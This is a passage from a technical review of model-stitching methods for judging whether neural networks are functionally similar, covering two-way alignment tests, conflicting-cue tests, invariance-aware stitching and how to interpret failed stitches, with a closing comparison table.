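Output targets constrain the connector much less. Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched pairs of networks that were easily fooled by adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to cause mistakes. They trained the connectors on such images, with either the true labels or the receiver's output probabilities as targets. The hybrids resisted adversarial examples better than either network, but were less accurate on ordinary images. This resistance came from the connector, and direct matching and FuLA didn't produce it.

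FuLA takes more compute than direct matching because every training step has to run through the receiver's late layers. It also doesn't exclude networks that rely on different cues, since these can still agree closely when stitched at a deep layer.

### Success in both directions

Stitching each network into the other and keeping the lower score excludes most distant layers, but the colour and digit networks still pass at some cuts. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, developed a stricter two-way test. Each network gets one trainable rotation, with a scaling factor, that divides its activations into a shared part and a remainder. The test then has three steps:

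1. Run both networks, usually on different inputs, and rotate their activations.
2. Replace the shared part of one network's activations with the other's, and keep the remainder.
3. Undo the rotation, run the remaining layers and check whether the output changes as the swap predicts.

Training covers swaps in both directions and swaps between two inputs to the same network. The score is the accuracy in the worst direction.

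Grant tested this on small recurrent networks that read between 1 and 20 symbols and then had to give the same number of responses. An ordinary stitch worked almost perfectly with a connector of rank 2, whereas the two-way test needed a shared part of about four dimensions. A stitch replaces the receiver's entire activation, so the connector only has to produce one activation that works for each behaviour. The connector can also use parts of the sender's activation that have no effect on the sender's own behaviour. The two-way test makes both harder, because the shared part has to work when combined with the rest of an activation from another input, and it has to affect both networks.

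The test distinguished recurrent networks from transformers trained on the same task. Their hidden states were fairly similar by CKA, but swapping the states between networks worked poorly. The transformers recount the symbols at every step, so changing one hidden state doesn't affect the later count the way it does in a recurrent network.

The method needs fewer trained maps than stitching when comparing many networks. Ten networks require ten rotations, whereas stitching them requires 90 one-way connectors. But Grant compared only two networks at a time and notes that aligning more at once could make the results worse. The shared part may also include activity irrelevant to behaviour.

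Two networks that rely on different cues could still pass this test. If both reduce each matched image to its class, the shared part can be just the class, and swapping it will work in both directions.

### Inputs where the cues conflict

Testing a hybrid on images where the cues conflict, such as a 7 on the background colour used for 3s, shows which cue it uses. Athanasiadis and colleagues ran a similar test on hybrids of an ImageNet network and a CIFAR-10 network, using markers that only the connector had seen in training. They measured how often the hybrid agreed with the receiver on marked test images, then calculated the excess over its agreement on images whose markers they had shuffled between classes. With ordinary stitching, every type of target, including direct matching and FuLA, produced an excess. The excess was greatest for markers in a fixed position for each class, and it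 largely disappeared when random noise replaced the markers.

This criterion excludes hybrids that rely on the tested cue when the receiver doesn't. It doesn't show what the sender uses, but running the intact sender on the same images would. The images are easy to make for coloured digits, but the researcher has to know which cue to test. Two networks could also share that cue and differ in another.

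### Invariance-aware stitching

Athanasiadis and colleagues propose a way to find such differences without naming a cue in advance. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, they require that images which look alike to the sender also look alike to the receiver. They call this forward–backward compatibility. The procedure is:

1. Take a training image x and start a second image x′ from random noise.
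2. Adjust the pixels of x′ for 200 steps to bring the sender's activations at the cut close to those for x.
3. Repeat this for every training image.
4. Train the connector on the generated images, with the receiver's response to x′ as the target.
5. Test the hybrid on normal images.

The generated image x′ keeps what the sender represents at the cut and can change everything else. If the receiver relies on something that changed, it responds differently to x′ than to x, and the connector learns the wrong response for x.

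Suppose the sender is a digit network, the receiver is a colour network, and the sender's activations at a late cut contain only the digit. For a 7 on purple, x′ contains whatever the sender classifies as a 7, but its background could be any of the ten colours. If all ten are equally common, the best connector makes the receiver give each colour a probability of 10%. On a normal image, the intact receiver gives purple a probability of 100%. The agreement probability is 0.1 / 1, or 10%, which is no better than guessing. An ordinary stitch trained on matched images could reach 100%, because every 7 in those images is on purple.

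This works only if the target comes from the receiver. If the researcher gives x′ the original label, 7, the connector learns the usual pairing and succeeds as before. Athanasiadis and colleagues found that true labels gave similar results on generated and normal images. They therefore treat invariance-aware stitching as a change to three kinds of target: the receiver's activations at the cut, its activations at the cut and later layers (FuLA), and its output probabilities.

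#### Networks with different cues

For the main comparison, they stitched four senders into one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, at nine cuts:

- the receiver itself
- a network trained from another random seed
- a network trained with SimCLR, followed by a classifier trained on labels
- a network trained on images with coloured markers that indicated the class

The last sender relied on a different cue, because networks trained on marked images scored only slightly above chance on ordinary CIFAR-10. Networks trained on ordinary images did about equally well with and without markers.

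Ordinary stitching gave high agreement at deep cuts for all four senders, whichever target the connector used. With invariance-aware stitching, agreement for the sender that used markers soon fell to chance as the cut got deeper. As expected, agreement fell least sharply for the receiver itself, more sharply for the other seed, and most sharply for the SimCLR network. FuLA and output probabilities gave similar results, while direct matching gave lower agreement throughout.

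The method also greatly reduced the excess agreement from markers that neither network had learned, often to nearly zero. The main findings held for a VGG-16, for small and larger vision transformers, and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

#### Robust and non-robust networks

Athanasiadis and colleagues also compared two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with two robust ones, which they had trained on equal numbers of normal and adversarial images. Each pixel value in the adversarial images differed from the original by at most 8/255 of its range. Balogh and Jelasity had reported in 2023 that robust and non-robust networks appear similar under task-loss stitching.

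With ordinary stitching, direct matching and FuLA showed smooth transitions for every pairing, on both normal and adversarial images. Output probabilities gave erratic results when the receiver was non-robust and the connector was trained on adversarial images. Invariance-aware stitching revealed differences between robust and non-robust networks even on normal images. Two robust networks consistently agreed more than any other pairing, including two non-robust ones.

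That last result affects how to interpret a low score. The changes that a non-robust network is insensitive to tend to vary between training runs, so one network may represent a generated image the same way as the original while another represents the two quite differently. Two networks that differ only in their seed can therefore score poorly even if they behave alike on photographs. This counts as a real difference only if the claim of similarity covers such unnatural images.

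#### Limits and cost

The test penalises a receiver that relies on information the sender discards, but not a sender that keeps more than the receiver needs. A sender that passed the pixels through unchanged would force x′ to equal x, making the test the same as ordinary stitching. An early layer of the colour network could pass for the same reason if it still carries the digit's strokes. The test therefore measures what a representation retains, which may include cues the network doesn't use.

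Athanasiadis and colleagues checked the generated images by giving the original to a network's early layers and the generated version to an identical receiver, and vice versa. Direct matching was almost perfect, so the two images had nearly the same representations at the cut. But on the ImageNet subset, connectors trained on output probabilities failed to find the trivial solution for the larger transformer. The researchers count this as a failed check, so low agreement with this combination is little evidence about the networks being compared.

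No target was best everywhere. Using output probabilities as the target generally gave the highest similarity between transformers, but the stitch exploited unfamiliar markers more. Direct matching best prevented this in the small transformer but usually gave the lowest similarity. FuLA generally gave higher similarity than direct matching and, in the other architectures, prevented the exploitation about as well. Athanasiadis and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between finding alignments that aren't obvious and avoiding cues the networks never learned. They tested only image classifiers and had no independent standard of functional similarity for judging which target is most faithful.

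The method takes a lot of compute. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 200 steps per image amount to 10 million image updates for one sender at one cut. Each new sender or cut needs its own set of generated images. Randomly cropping or flipping these images could break their match with the originals, so the connectors had to train without the usual augmentation.

### What a failed stitch means

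Stricter criteria produce more failures, and researchers disagree about what a failure shows. Balogh and Jelasity consider task-loss stitching suitable for showing that two representations are not functionally similar, even though some of its successes are misleading. A stitch trained on task loss can use any activations that give the right answer, so its failure is stronger evidence of a difference than a failure under a stricter method. Smith and colleagues reply that a failed stitch supports no conclusion, because training may not have found a good enough map.

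Results with foundation models support this objection. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* stitched DINOv2 into SigLIP2 after layer 2 and compared several ways of training and building the connector on fMoW:

| Connector | Training before the task loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer | None | 25.1% |
| Two-layer | Matching activations at the cut | 33.1% |
| Two-layer | Matching the receiver's final features | 51.7% |
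| Linear | Matching the receiver's final features | 26.1% |

Better preparation doubled the accuracy with the same networks and the same type of connector, so the first result isn't clear evidence of incompatibility. The paper attributes the failure to the long chain of frozen layers between the connector and the output, which makes training hard from a random start. The linear connector still did badly after the better preparation, so one could argue more narrowly that these layers aren't linearly compatible, although a linear connector at the same depth reached 50.3% in the opposite direction.

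Poor optimisation is a less plausible explanation for some failures. With direct matching, a full least-squares fit gives the best affine match to the training activations, so poor optimisation can't explain a poor match. Just before the final classifier, training a plain affine connector on the task loss is also a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in an inferior local minimum. At earlier cuts, a researcher can use the same training settings on a pair known to be compatible. If that stitch works and the other repeatedly fails, the training method is less likely to be the cause.

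In one such case from the foundation-model experiments, hybrids that used CLIP, an older image-and-text model, as the sender did worse than the stronger receiver stitched to itself. CLIP also did poorly when stitched to itself, so the paper suggests that CLIP had discarded information the task required. Hybrids with CLIP as the receiver did well.

The sender can contain all the information the receiver needs even when there is a genuine stitching failure. In the XOR example, no affine connector can stitch the two input bits into the final readout, although the bits determine the answer. The failure shows that the receiver's remaining layers can't use the sender's representation through that type of connector, which is a form of functional dissimilarity, as Balogh and Jelasity say.

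### The criteria compared

In the table, M marks a verdict based on published measurements, and R marks one based on reasoning about the criterion. "Distant layers" means a late layer stitched into a much earlier one, where Hernandez and colleagues found unexpectedly high accuracy. If similarity means the same cue and the same role, only the pairs with different seeds should pass.

Most of the criteria don't apply to clustered noise, because no image produced it and so there is no image to give the intact receiver for comparison. Noise also can't act as a receiver. For distant layers, the verdicts on conflicting cues and invariance-aware stitching depend on both layers belonging to the same network. The invariance-aware verdict also depends on the target being the receiver's output. If two images match at a late layer of a network, the network's output is the same for both, so the generated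 images don't reveal any difference.

| Criterion | Different seeds | Different cues | Clustered noise | Distant layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | Pass (M) | Pass (M) | Pass at later cuts (M) | Pass (M) |
| Agreement on each input | Pass (M) | Pass at deep cuts (M) | Not applicable (R) | Pass (R) |
| Self-stitching baseline | Pass (R) | Pass (M) | Pass at later cuts (R) | Pass (M) |
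| Direct matching | Mixed (M) | Pass at deep cuts (M) | Not applicable (R) | Mostly fail (M) |
| FuLA | Pass (M) | Pass at deep cuts (M) | Not applicable (R) | Pass (M) |
| Stitching in both directions | Pass (M) | Pass at some cuts (M) | Not applicable (R) | Mostly fail (M) |
| Conflicting cues | Pass (R) | Fail unless the sender carries the receiver's cue (R) | Not applicable (R) | Pass (R) |
| Invariance-aware stitching | Lower agreement than a self-stitch (M) | Fail at deep cuts (M) | Not applicable (R) | Pass (R) |
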